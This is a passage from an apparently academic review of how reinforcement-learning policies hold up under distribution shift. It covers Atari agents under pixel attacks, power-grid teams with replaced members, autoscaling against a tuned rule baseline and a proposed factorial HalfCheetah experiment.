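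These tests are therefore out-of-distribution only relative to the last stage of training. A good score may show that the agent learned something general, or that the last stage did not destroy what the model learned in pretraining. SFT's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% clearly shows that training destroyed an ability the model already had. The same seems to have happened to the BabyAI agent in WebShop, where the model did better before reinforcement learning.

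Conversely, a condition can be present in the last stage of training but unfamiliar from pretraining. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compared two agents that edited files differently. One used ordinary shell commands, which are common in pretraining text, and the other used a specialised patching tool. Each agent trained with the tools it would use in the test. The agent with the patching tool still succeeded less often (48.6% against 54.4%), and the system could not parse 11.7% of that agent's replies after training.

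Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also include solutions to the test tasks, since WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI and many of the maths problems in the SPIRAL tests were public years before the model was released. Lv and colleagues guarded against this by replacing the names and phone numbers in their map data with random ones and using separate databases for training and testing. The agent could not have memorised the answers, although its pretraining data probably described many similar map tools.

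Xi and colleagues tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. This partly controls for leaked material, because any such material was available to the model in both tests, but training could still make a model better at retrieving answers it had already memorised. In SPIRAL, training against a random opponent did not improve reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on these games would have brought out the same answers.

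## Atari players and power-grid controllers under one test protocol

In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) track a frozen policy's score from episode to episode, whereas most of the tests so far reduce performance under new conditions to a single average. Their protocol is inspired by car crash tests. They apply it to Atari players, which act alone, and to a team of agents that control buildings on a power grid.

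### What an average can hide

Suppose three policies run while conditions slowly get worse, and a tester averages their returns over five blocks of episodes.

| Policy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 |

The averages are equal, but anyone who has to keep one of these policies running should choose A. If the tester had stopped after two blocks, C would have looked best, with an average of 14.5. Fujimoto and colleagues use a similar example to argue that testers should report how performance changes over time.

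### A control run with the same seeds

When the experimenter can choose the moment of the shift, the protocol compares two sets of runs:

1. Run the trained policy with ten random seeds, and introduce the shift at a chosen episode.
2. Run it again with the same ten seeds and no shift.
3. Compare how much the score changed in each set.

The comparison uses difference-in-differences, a standard method for estimating the effect of an intervention:

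effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose an Atari player averages 20 points per episode before an attack on its images and 12 afterwards. In the control runs, its average falls from 20 to 18 because the later levels are harder.

| Runs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Control | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The attack costs 6 points per episode, not 8. Over 50 episodes the cumulative effect is −300 points.

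The method assumes that without the attack, both sets of runs would have changed by the same amount. This is often doubtful with real robots, since no two are quite alike. In a deterministic simulator, runs with the same seed are identical until the shift, so the "before" terms cancel and the effect is 12 − 18 = −6. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that calculations on graphics processors can differ slightly even with the same seed, and that their method doesn't cover environments that are themselves random.

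### A forecast when nobody controls the timing

After deployment, shifts come at unknown times and there is no control run. For this case the protocol fits a trend to the scores so far and extends it by 100 episodes. The forecast for h episodes ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

where ℓₜ is the current level of the scores, bₜ is their current slope and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. After each episode, the method updates both estimates from the new score yₜ:

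ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φbₜ₋₁

The constants α and β set how quickly old scores lose their influence. If the level is 18, the slope is −0.5 and φ is 0.9, the forecast is about 15.1 after ten episodes and levels off at 13.5. Without damping, the forecast would be −32 after 100 episodes, a score that is impossible in most games.

Fujimoto and colleagues surround the forecast with a prediction interval meant to contain 99% of future scores. They chose 99% because 95% intervals tend to be too narrow with this method. They count one algorithm as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap.

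This is a demanding rule. Suppose one policy averages 10 and another 12, and both vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 3. Each 99% interval extends nearly 8 points either way, so the two overlap heavily even if thousands of episodes have established that the second policy is better on average. The forecast also can't account for a kind of shift that has not yet occurred. Running the policy for another 100 episodes and counting how many scores fall inside the interval would test whether its coverage is close to 99%.

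### Atari players with altered images

For the single-agent test, Fujimoto and colleagues downloaded two trained players for each of nine Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Qbert. One had learned with PPO and the other with A2C, a simpler method that doesn't limit how much each update changes the policy. Each player played 100 games, and the attack began at the halfway point.

The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction does more harm:

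o′ = o + ε · sign(∂L/∂o)

Here o is the image and L is a loss that rises as the network becomes less likely to pick the action it would otherwise have chosen. The attack changes the image but not the game, so it is an observation shift. The attacker needs the gradients of the policy's network, unlike the trained opponents of the Go programs, which could only make legal moves.

A small change to every pixel can do a lot of damage because the effects add up. Suppose the score for one action is a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.71. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.008.

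Performance generally fell as ε rose, and it differed clearly from the control runs at 0.5 and above. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.5 is half the full range, and a person would easily notice a change that large.

Under constant attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. In Qbert and Space Invaders, PPO's cumulative loss was much larger at the highest values of ε. In Asteroids and Road Runner, A2C lost nothing and may have gained slightly. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that these A2C players are more robust to constant attack.

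Part of the difference may arise because PPO scored much higher than A2C before any attack. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* lists an average of 15,542.5 points without attack, and its *A2C Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* lists 3,752.5. If PPO lost a quarter of its score, it would lose more points than A2C had. The protocol ranks algorithms by cumulative effect, which can favour a weak player, as the generalisation gap can. There was only one trained player per method and game, so the ten seeds show how much the results vary between test runs, but not between training runs.

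When the attacks came at random times, the ordering mostly reversed. PPO's forecast was higher than A2C's in most games, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. PPO seems to have recovered whenever the images were clean. In Breakout, stronger attacks made PPO's interval narrower because it no longer reached its highest scores. A narrow interval can result from consistently low scores, although Fujimoto and colleagues treat it as a sign of robustness.

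An attack makes the game harder to see, so some loss of performance is unavoidable. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a motorway, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Normally the paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle instead of from the ball itself.

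Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did worse overall than in the original games. Agents that work from a list of objects instead of pixels lost the least, about 20%. In a study with 128 people, players kept up their scores in many of the variations. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they could still learn during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the agents' weights were frozen. Still, if a frozen policy does worse when the cars stop, it has clearly learned something other than just avoiding cars.

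### Replacing members of a power-grid team

The multi-agent test uses PowerGridworld, a simulator that Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built for energy systems. Each agent controls one building's heating and cooling, solar panels and battery. It loses reward when the rooms are uncomfortable and when it uses energy. The buildings share a connection to the grid, and if its voltage leaves the permitted range, the agents split a large penalty. In the original example with three buildings, solar output drops suddenly while demand is high, and the voltage stays within limits only if the agents coordinate.

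Fujimoto and colleagues trained a group of five agents with PPO, and a second group of five that reached a similar score. Halfway through a test, they replaced members of the first group.

| Replacement | Effect on the group's performance |
|---|---|
| One or two agents from the other group | Slight |
| Three agents from the other group | Sharp fall |
| One untrained agent | Larger fall than with three from the other group |

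They conclude that in this environment a group can cope with losing a minority of its members, but not a majority. This is hard to generalize, though, because a team of three outsiders and two original agents is also the outside group with two of its members replaced. If replacing a minority were always safe, that team should have done well. Either the outside group coped less well with replacements than the original one, or it mattered which buildings got new agents. One group of each kind is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

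The voltage penalty could also explain why the fall was so sudden, because the penalty is zero as long as the voltage stays within limits. Suppose five agents share a connection that can carry 60 kilowatts at a critical moment, and each original agent draws 10 and each outsider 15. The total is 55 with one outsider and 60 with two, both of which are safe, but with three it is 65 and every agent is penalized. Coordination could then worsen steadily with no visible loss until the total exceeded the limit.

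An untrained agent causes a different problem because it can't run even its own building. Part of the loss comes from having a worse partner, as with the human model in Overcooked. Training the other four agents with it from the start would show how large that part is.

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest trying training methods designed for unfamiliar teammates. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang and Durugkar, 2024) later introduced one for teams in which the number and type of outsiders vary. Agents learn a summary of their teammates' behavior and use it to choose actions. The method improved returns over the baselines in simple particle worlds and StarCraft II, and it helped with teammates the agents had not met in training. Wang and Durugkar did not test it on power grids.

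The Atari and power-grid results can't be ranked against each other, even though the tests use the same protocol. Game points and building rewards are different units, and converting both to percentages would not make the shifts equally strong, because nobody knows what value of ε corresponds to replacing two agents out of five. The Atari attacker also used the policy's own gradients to find harmful changes, whereas the outside agents in the power-grid test were not selected to do damage. A larger loss in one test would therefore not show that single-agent or multi-agent policies are more fragile in general.

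### Learning on after the shift

Wibowo and colleagues also followed performance over time, but let their agents keep learning. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and a target, and the agent sees only the cells around it. They trained agents with deep Q-learning (DQN), A2C and PPO for 400 episodes, with five runs of each. After episode 250 they changed one of the five components of their taxonomy:

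- Initial state: the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- Observation: its view shifts by one cell in both directions.
- Policy implementation: the computer rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action.
- Dynamics: the obstacles begin to move one cell per step.
- Reward: the reward for reaching the target falls from 10 to 1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle shrinks from 10 to 1, and each move costs more.

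Immediate impact is the success rate just after the shift minus the rate just before it, which should capture zero-shot performance. But each run's success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. The measure thus depends on just five episodes, the first after the shift in each of the five runs. The largest impact, −0.020 for DQN with the new starting side, means that all five runs failed that episode. When the view shifted, DQN's immediate impact was only −0.016, but its success rate later fell from about 0.96 to a low of 0.17.

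The shift adaptation score summarises what happens over the next 150 episodes in a number from 0 to 1:

score = √(F × E) ÷ [1 + (T/H)(1 − R)(1 − E)]

E is the success rate at the end, and F is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted towards the pre-shift average. T is the time until the success rate reaches 0.9, H is 150 episodes, and R is the rise from the lowest point to the end. For DQN with the shifted view, E was 0.612, F was 0.644, T was 127.6 and R was 0.444. The numerator is 0.628 and the denominator is 1.184, so the score is 0.53.

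| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Shifted view | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Rounded outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| New rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN performed best with moving obstacles, the change on which A2C and PPO performed worst. DQN performed worst with the new starting side, which gave A2C its second-best result. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.837 and 0.386 is large.

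The score F can be higher for an agent that lost more performance. If two agents both average 0.5 after a shift, and one had averaged 0.9 before it and the other 0.5, F is 0.63 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The recovery target of 0.9 also favors DQN, because A2C and PPO had averaged only 0.81 and 0.73 before the shift and had to exceed those averages to count as recovered after a fall.

PPO's result with rounded outputs shows why a control run is still necessary when agents keep learning. Its average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after the change, but PPO was still improving at that point and improved more in the runs without any change, so the rise is not evidence that rounding helped.

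### A fixed rule as a yardstick

A web service needs more computers when traffic is heavy, but idle ones cost money. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained policies to balance the two in a simulator based on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Every 15 seconds, the policy receives figures such as processor load and response time, and can add or remove up to two copies of the service. Each running copy lowers its reward, as does a violation, which occurs when responses are too slow or too many requests fail.

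The policies trained only on "variable" traffic, which wanders at random between 30 and 250 requests per minute. Zhang and colleagues then froze them and tested them on five other patterns. They compared them with a rule that aims to keep processors 70% busy:

copies needed = current copies × load ÷ 70, rounded up

For example, three copies at 90% load give 3.86, so the rule runs four. The table shows average violations over five seeds and how much more PPO spent than the rule.

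| Traffic | PPO violations | Rule violations | PPO's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable (training) | 12.6 | 10.8 | 13% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Bursty | 13.7 | 30.0 | 24% |
| Sudden spike ("flash") | 19.1 | 15.0 | 43% |

Neither PPO nor the rule had any violations on the three patterns, so the patterns were probably just easy, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO generalised to them. They also conclude that PPO failed to extrapolate to bursty and flash traffic. On bursty traffic, however, PPO had only 1.1 more violations than on its training traffic, while the rule had 19.2 more, so PPO coped with the harder traffic much better, although at a higher cost. On flash traffic, PPO's violations rose by 6.5 and the rule's by 4.2, but PPO's results varied so much between seeds that this difference could easily be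 chance.

Subtracting the rule's change from PPO's change is again difference-in-differences. The rule didn't learn from any traffic pattern, so it can't have overfitted to one, and its losses can be used to estimate how much harder the new conditions are. The estimate is rough because some patterns can be especially hard for the rule. Bursts probably are, since the rule reacts only after the load has risen.

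A baseline also shows whether a policy was worth training. PPO was more expensive than the rule on all six patterns and had fewer violations on only one. On flash traffic, the rule had fewer violations than any of the six learning methods tested, although Zhang and colleagues mention it as another case where learned policies have the advantage. The rule has to be properly tuned, because almost any policy looks good next to a badly tuned rule. Zhang and colleagues suspect that badly tuned rules explain some of the large gains in earlier work on the same problem.

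The power-grid test could use the same kind of baseline. Testers could replace one of the five agents with an ordinary thermostat and a simple battery schedule, which would be competent but would not share the other agents' learned patterns of behavior. Comparing the resulting performance loss with the loss from substituting an untrained agent would help separate the effect of an unfamiliar controller from the effect of a bad one.

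## How single-agent and multi-agent failures compare

The table gives one main result from each of the nine cases. The policy under test had frozen weights in every case, although in Go the opponent had trained against that policy.

| Case | What changed | Weights frozen? | Measure | Main loss | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Levels | Yes | Levels solved | 99% to 67%, after 100 training levels | More training levels |
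| RL-ViGen, hand tasks | Camera, hard setting | Yes | Success rate | 86% to 16% (PIE-G) | Training on the most influential pixels (SGQN: 89% to 51%) |
| HalfCheetah | Sensor noise of 0.10 | Yes | Return | 5,751 to 901 | No remedy in this test |
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | Partner from another training run | Yes | Score | 200 to 10 | Practice with varied frozen partners (140 with a new partner) |
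| Melting Pot, Stag Hunt | Seven hare hunters as co-players | Yes | Average return of the tested agents | 41.6 to 2.4 (reward-sharing agents) | Selfish training (29.5 to 26.4) |
| Go | Opponent trained to win | Yes, for KataGo | Games lost | 97% | Ring positions in training, until attackers retrained |
| Drone racing | Rivals on the track | Yes | Races finished | Drones trained alone failed to finish most simulated races | Practice against varied rivals |
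| Language models, card game | Values of the face cards | Yes | Hands solved | 92% to 76% | Varied rules and worked reasoning, in supervised training only (97% to 89%) |
| Atari and power grid | Attacked images; three of five teammates | Yes | Score over time | Clear fall in both | No remedy in these tests |

These losses are not a reliable way to rank the cases because, as with the Atari and power-grid results, nobody knows whether the changes were equally strong. Many rows also show one of the worst results in their case. Milder results include a 26% loss for self-play agents with new partners in Cramped Room and a 34% loss for the runner with noisy motors.

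### What the failures share

For the policy under test, co-players with fixed policies are part of the dynamics. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a Melting Pot test as a smaller game among only the m players under test. With one player under test (m = 1), the limit on how much a change in dynamics can lower the policy's return also applies to a change of partner, as long as the rewards stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues point out that what a change in another agent is called depends on whether one describes the interaction from one agent's side or for all agents jointly.

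Varying the training conditions also helps single agents and teams in much the same way, mainly against changes in the conditions that were varied. The largest test of this in teams is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It trained teams on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids, then froze their policies and applied 13 kinds of disturbance. Six altered what the agents observed, six altered their actions, and one used the worst of 50 random settings of physical properties such as mass.

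A team's robustness to one disturbance of its observations predicted its robustness to other observation disturbances fairly well, but predicted its robustness to disturbed actions or physics less well. MADDPG, an algorithm that adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped best with disturbed actions, while two methods based on PPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues' conclusion that robustness does not generalise across kinds of disturbance is too strong, because the correlation between kinds was weaker but not absent. In Overcooked, for example, self-play in many kitchens also improved scores with new partners.

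High training scores predict test scores poorly in both single-agent and multi-agent settings. The four Hanabi methods all scored about 24 in self-play but between 2.5 and 22 in cross-play. However, Li and colleagues found that the teams that scored highest without disturbances also tended to be the most robust to mild ones. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

### Small changes in several co-players

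One proposed difference is that small changes add up across agents. Suppose four co-players each depart from their old behaviour with probability 0.05 at a given step, independently of one another. All four behave as before with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so their joint behaviour changes with probability of about 0.19. For n co-players with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

P(at least one departs) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

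If p = 0.05 for every agent, this gives 0.37 for nine co-players and 0.54 for fifteen. An agent has fifteen co-players in Melting Pot's largest games.

The formula assumes that the co-players change independently. If one software update alters all four, the probability of a change stays at 0.05, but all four change together. If no two co-players ever change at the same time, the probability is 0.20. Copies of one network are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. For example, the four identical drones flew the same line into the first gate.

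The 0.19 probability also applies to a single step. If steps are independent too, the probability of at least one departure in ten steps is 0.87. But a departure may be harmless. In the power-grid test, replacing two of the five agents had little effect, while replacing three had a large one.

This calculation also applies to the parts of a single robot. A robot with four motors that each slip with probability 0.05 has the same 0.19 probability of at least one failure. A fair comparison must therefore use a single robot and a team with equal numbers of parts that can fail.

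### Competent strangers

A task for one agent can also have several equally good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the agent only has to agree with itself. Separately trained agents have to agree with each other, which is why self-play agents matched so rarely in the lever game. Suppose a task has k equally good conventions and every training run settles on one at random. Then n agents from different runs all share a convention with probability

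1 / kⁿ⁻¹

If a kitchen has two ways round, two cooks agree half the time and four cooks agree one time in eight.

The clearest difference between the two settings is that a multi-agent system can fail even when no part of it has become worse. Two cooks trained with different partners can fail together although each still does well with its old partner, whereas a runner with noisy sensors has lost information. An engineer could produce a similar failure in a single robot by joining the front half of one trained network to the back half of another, but would have little reason to, while cars from different manufacturers have to share a road.

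The difference matters only if the conventions clash, which may be why the simulated team of observers and drones showed no clear drop in performance with an unfamiliar teammate.

### Opponents that respond

An opponent can look for a policy's weakness and keep exploiting it, as the ring attackers did against KataGo. A physical condition such as gravity does not change in response to a runner's mistakes.

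Whether something searches for the policy's mistakes matters more than whether the test has one agent or several. Single-agent tests can include an attacker, as the Atari test did, and some multi-agent tests, such as Melting Pot, have none. In the smaller poker game, a trained attacker that removed actions did more than twice as much damage as removing them at random.

Searching for inputs that make a policy fail is easier in practice when the policy interacts with other agents. Someone who wants to alter a robot's camera images needs access to the camera or its software, but a Go player can attack a Go-playing policy with legal moves.

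Partners can also reduce losses by adapting to an agent's mistakes, which noise does not do. For example, people who noticed that an Overcooked agent kept trying to walk through them moved aside. Testing with partners whose policies are frozen can therefore overstate the loss with cooperative people and understate the loss against a determined opponent.

### Changing the number of agents

A test of whether a team is more fragile than a single agent would ideally change only the number of agents. HalfCheetah seems well suited to this because it also exists as a two-agent task, in which each agent controls three of the six joints. Gu and colleagues trained MAPPO and independent PPO on this version and found that both methods did worse with noise in the two agents' observations, actions or rewards. MAPPO's performance fell less when the researchers disturbed only some of the agents or signals.

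These results can't be compared with single-agent PPO's losses of 84% with noisy sensors and 34% with noisy motors, because the two-agent runners were trained with the noise, while the single-agent runner was first exposed to it in the test. Gu and colleagues also trained single-agent PPO with noise, which would be a closer comparison, but they present both sets of results only as graphs.

The smaller loss when only some agents are disrupted is also unsurprising, because less noise enters the system. Li and colleagues partly allowed for this by setting the disturbance to 0.1 when it affected every agent and to 0.2 when it affected only one. Robustness to one type of disturbance was again a weaker guide to robustness to the other, but the size of the disturbance and the number of affected agents changed together, so either could be responsible.

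*Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) came closer to a matched comparison. Its simulated crawler is a row of 12 suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction runs along the body automatically, and the learner decides only which suckers grip the ground. The reward depends on forward speed. Gagliardi and Seminara divided control among different numbers of agents but kept the same body and the same learning method, tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every combination of observation and action.

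They then froze the best policy of each kind and made suckers fail. In one test, a randomly chosen sucker acted at random at each step. In the other, the sucker at the head failed permanently.

| Control | Springs each agent observes | Values in each inner agent's table | Speed lost, one random failure | Speed lost, head failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 agents, one sucker each | 2 (1 at each end) | 8 | About 20% | 60% |
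| 2 agents, six suckers each | 5 | 2,048 | Under 10% | Under 20% |
| 1 agent | 11 | 8.4 million | Under 10% | Well below 60% |

A failed sucker on a crawler amounts to a faulty motor when one agent controls the crawler, and to a co-player that suddenly behaves differently when control is divided among 12 agents. The failure hurt performance more in the 12-agent crawlers, which were also slower before any sucker failed. The single agent was about 17% faster than 12 agents with their own policies.

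But the amount of information changed along with the number of agents. Gagliardi and Seminara suggest that the centralised policies tolerate a failed sucker because they respond to the state of the whole body. Letting each of the 12 agents observe all 11 springs could test this explanation. Each table would then need only 4,096 values, so the experiment looks feasible. Two agents also coped better with head failure than one did, so having fewer agents did not always help.

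*Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025) found a different result when it tested teams of four-legged robots with loads they had not carried in training. With two robots, a single controller for both did no better than separate controllers, perhaps because joint control is harder to learn. The results for larger teams don't isolate the effect of team size, because two robots carried a log, three a barrel and five a couch. Continuous information about the points of contact with the load reduced the drop rate by 2.3 percentage points for the log and 33.5 for the couch, but the couch was also heavier and more irregular.

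In *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), separate agents for a humanoid's arms and legs learned faster than a single policy and reached a higher reward. These results are from training and don't measure performance after conditions change. The single policy also had to learn from the sum of all the arm and leg rewards, so the learning signal differed as well as the number of agents. The drone comparison has a similar limitation, because the rival and the reward changed together.

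### Varying levels and co-players separately

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) used four grid games, keeping the number of players fixed within each game and varying what the agents trained with. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. The other two games were Overcooked, with two players, and Capture the Flag, with two teams of two.

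The researchers trained agents in self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. The generalisation gap approached zero at around 1,000 training levels in all four games.

To measure the effect of co-players, they trained populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag, each on a single level. The first run at every population size used the same level, the second used another, and so on, so that differences between levels could not distort the comparison. They then tested agents from different populations together on their training level.

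The table gives F-statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. Without any effect, F would be around 1.

| Game | Effect of more levels on the gap | Effect of a larger population on performance |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | F = 4.8, p = 0.0025 | F = 0.06, p = 1.0 |
| Traffic Navigation | F = 314.9, p < 0.001 | F = 0.22, p = 1.0 |
| Overcooked | F = 106.8, p < 0.001 | F = 5.2, p = 0.008 |
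| Capture the Flag | F = 12.8, p < 0.001 | Elo rating from 751 to 1,145 |

The Elo difference means the population of 16 should win about nine games in ten against an agent trained only with itself. Most of the benefit came while the population was small. Going from one agent to two added 185 points, while going from 8 to 16 added 22.

Larger populations did not help in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation, although their members' behavior varied more. McKee and colleagues measured the probability that two agents from a population would choose different actions in the same situation, and it rose with population size in every game. But different actions can lead to the same outcome, so this measure may overstate how much strategies differed. In Traffic Navigation, avoiding whatever is in the way may also be enough to cope with most strangers. These two games had only five runs per population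 size, compared with 20 in Overcooked, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Training on more levels sometimes reduced performance on familiar ones. In Capture the Flag, the agents' rating on new levels rose from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000. Their rating on the training level peaked at 1,245 with 100 levels and fell to 1,124 with 10,000.

In HarvestPatch, an agent's score can also depend heavily on how the other players were trained. The highest rewards went to agents that had trained on one level and joined five players trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents that had trained on 10,000 levels and joined five players trained on one. A high reward may mean that the other players left plenty of apples.

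In these performance tests, McKee and colleagues varied the levels while keeping one agent in the population, and varied the population while keeping one level. They also trained some HarvestPatch populations of four agents on 1,000 levels, but used them only to compare how differently the agents behaved. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the two benefits add up. We also can't compare the effect sizes, because agents were tested on new levels in the first case and on a familiar level in the second.

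### What different benchmarks can test

| Design | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated levels (CoinRun) | Low once the generator exists | Clean separation of training and test levels | Low, since new levels resemble the old ones |
| Disturbed simulator (HalfCheetah) | Low | Exact size of each disturbance | Limited, since real faults are rarely simple noise |
| Altered scenes (RL-ViGen) | Moderate | Good, unless several features change at once | Moderate |
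| Cross-play (Hanabi, Overcooked) | Many training runs | Same physics, but conventions arise by chance | Limited, since the partners come from similar training |
| Designed co-players (Melting Pot) | Training and checking each bot | Same physics and chosen behaviour | Depends on the behaviour designers include |
| Trained attackers (Go) | High | Shows that a weakness exists, not how common it is | High if somebody wants the policy to fail |
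| People or real machines | High per trial | Weak, since people adapt and hardware varies | Highest |

Cross-play gets many tests out of few training runs. Twelve separately trained agents form 66 pairs, while twelve single-agent policies give only twelve scores in each new condition. However, the 66 results are not independent, because each agent appears in eleven pairs. An agent that adapts unusually little to its partners would lower all eleven of its pairs' scores.

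Testing many conditions takes a lot of computing time, even in simulation. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours on high-end consumer graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card. Most studies cover much less. Wibowo and colleagues classified a selection of robustness and adaptation studies and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

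A simulator with added disturbances is the best starting point for comparing one agent with several, because the experimenter can keep the body and the task the same. Tests with people or real machines would be more useful later, to check whether the result holds outside the simulator.

### A factorial test

A factorial test combines every setting of each factor with every setting of the others. HalfCheetah would suit this purpose, because one policy can drive both legs or two policies can drive one each. The experiment could work as follows:

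1. Train three kinds of controller: one policy for both legs, two policies that each observe all 17 readings, and two policies that each observe only their own leg and the torso.
2. Train each kind with fixed or varied physics, and with the usual or a varied driver for the back leg. In the varied condition, a frozen policy from another training run drives the back leg in half of the episodes. If a single policy controls both legs, the simulator overrides its commands to the back leg.
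3. Freeze all the policies and test them with normal or changed physics, and with the usual or an unfamiliar driver for the back leg. The unfamiliar driver must run well with its own front leg.

This gives 12 training conditions. Ten random seeds for each would require 120 training runs and, over four tests, produce 480 average scores. Comparing the single policy with the two fully informed ones would show the effect of dividing control. Comparing the two kinds of divided controller would show the effect of information, which the crawler experiment couldn't separate from the effect of dividing control.

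As in the box example, some of the loss will be unavoidable. To estimate that part, the researchers could train a reference controller of the same kind from scratch in each new condition. The avoidable loss is the reference's score minus the runner's score in that condition. The researchers could then adjust the change in physics until it lowers the reference score about as much as the unfamiliar driver does.

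Write L for the avoidable loss. The main result would be

(L two policies, new driver − L two policies, new physics) − (L one policy, new driver − L one policy, new physics)

A positive value would mean that dividing control makes a runner more sensitive to unfamiliar agents than its general sensitivity to change would explain. The researchers should calculate the uncertainty from differences between training runs, because all the episodes in one run, even thousands, come from the same runner.

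Each kind of controller should also get the same amount of tuning, because training settings such as the learning rate mattered more than the choice of algorithm in half of Li and colleagues' 18 tasks. The tuning should use only training scores. Li and colleagues' early-stopping method selected saved networks partly by their robustness, which lets the test conditions influence the result.

A separate test could measure the effect of searching for weaknesses. The researchers would try 50 physics settings and 50 unfamiliar drivers on each runner, so that both searches have the same number of attempts, and compare the worst score in each set with the average. They should also repeat the whole experiment in Overcooked, with either one policy moving both cooks or two policies moving one each, because running may involve fewer clashing conventions than cooking in a narrow kitchen.
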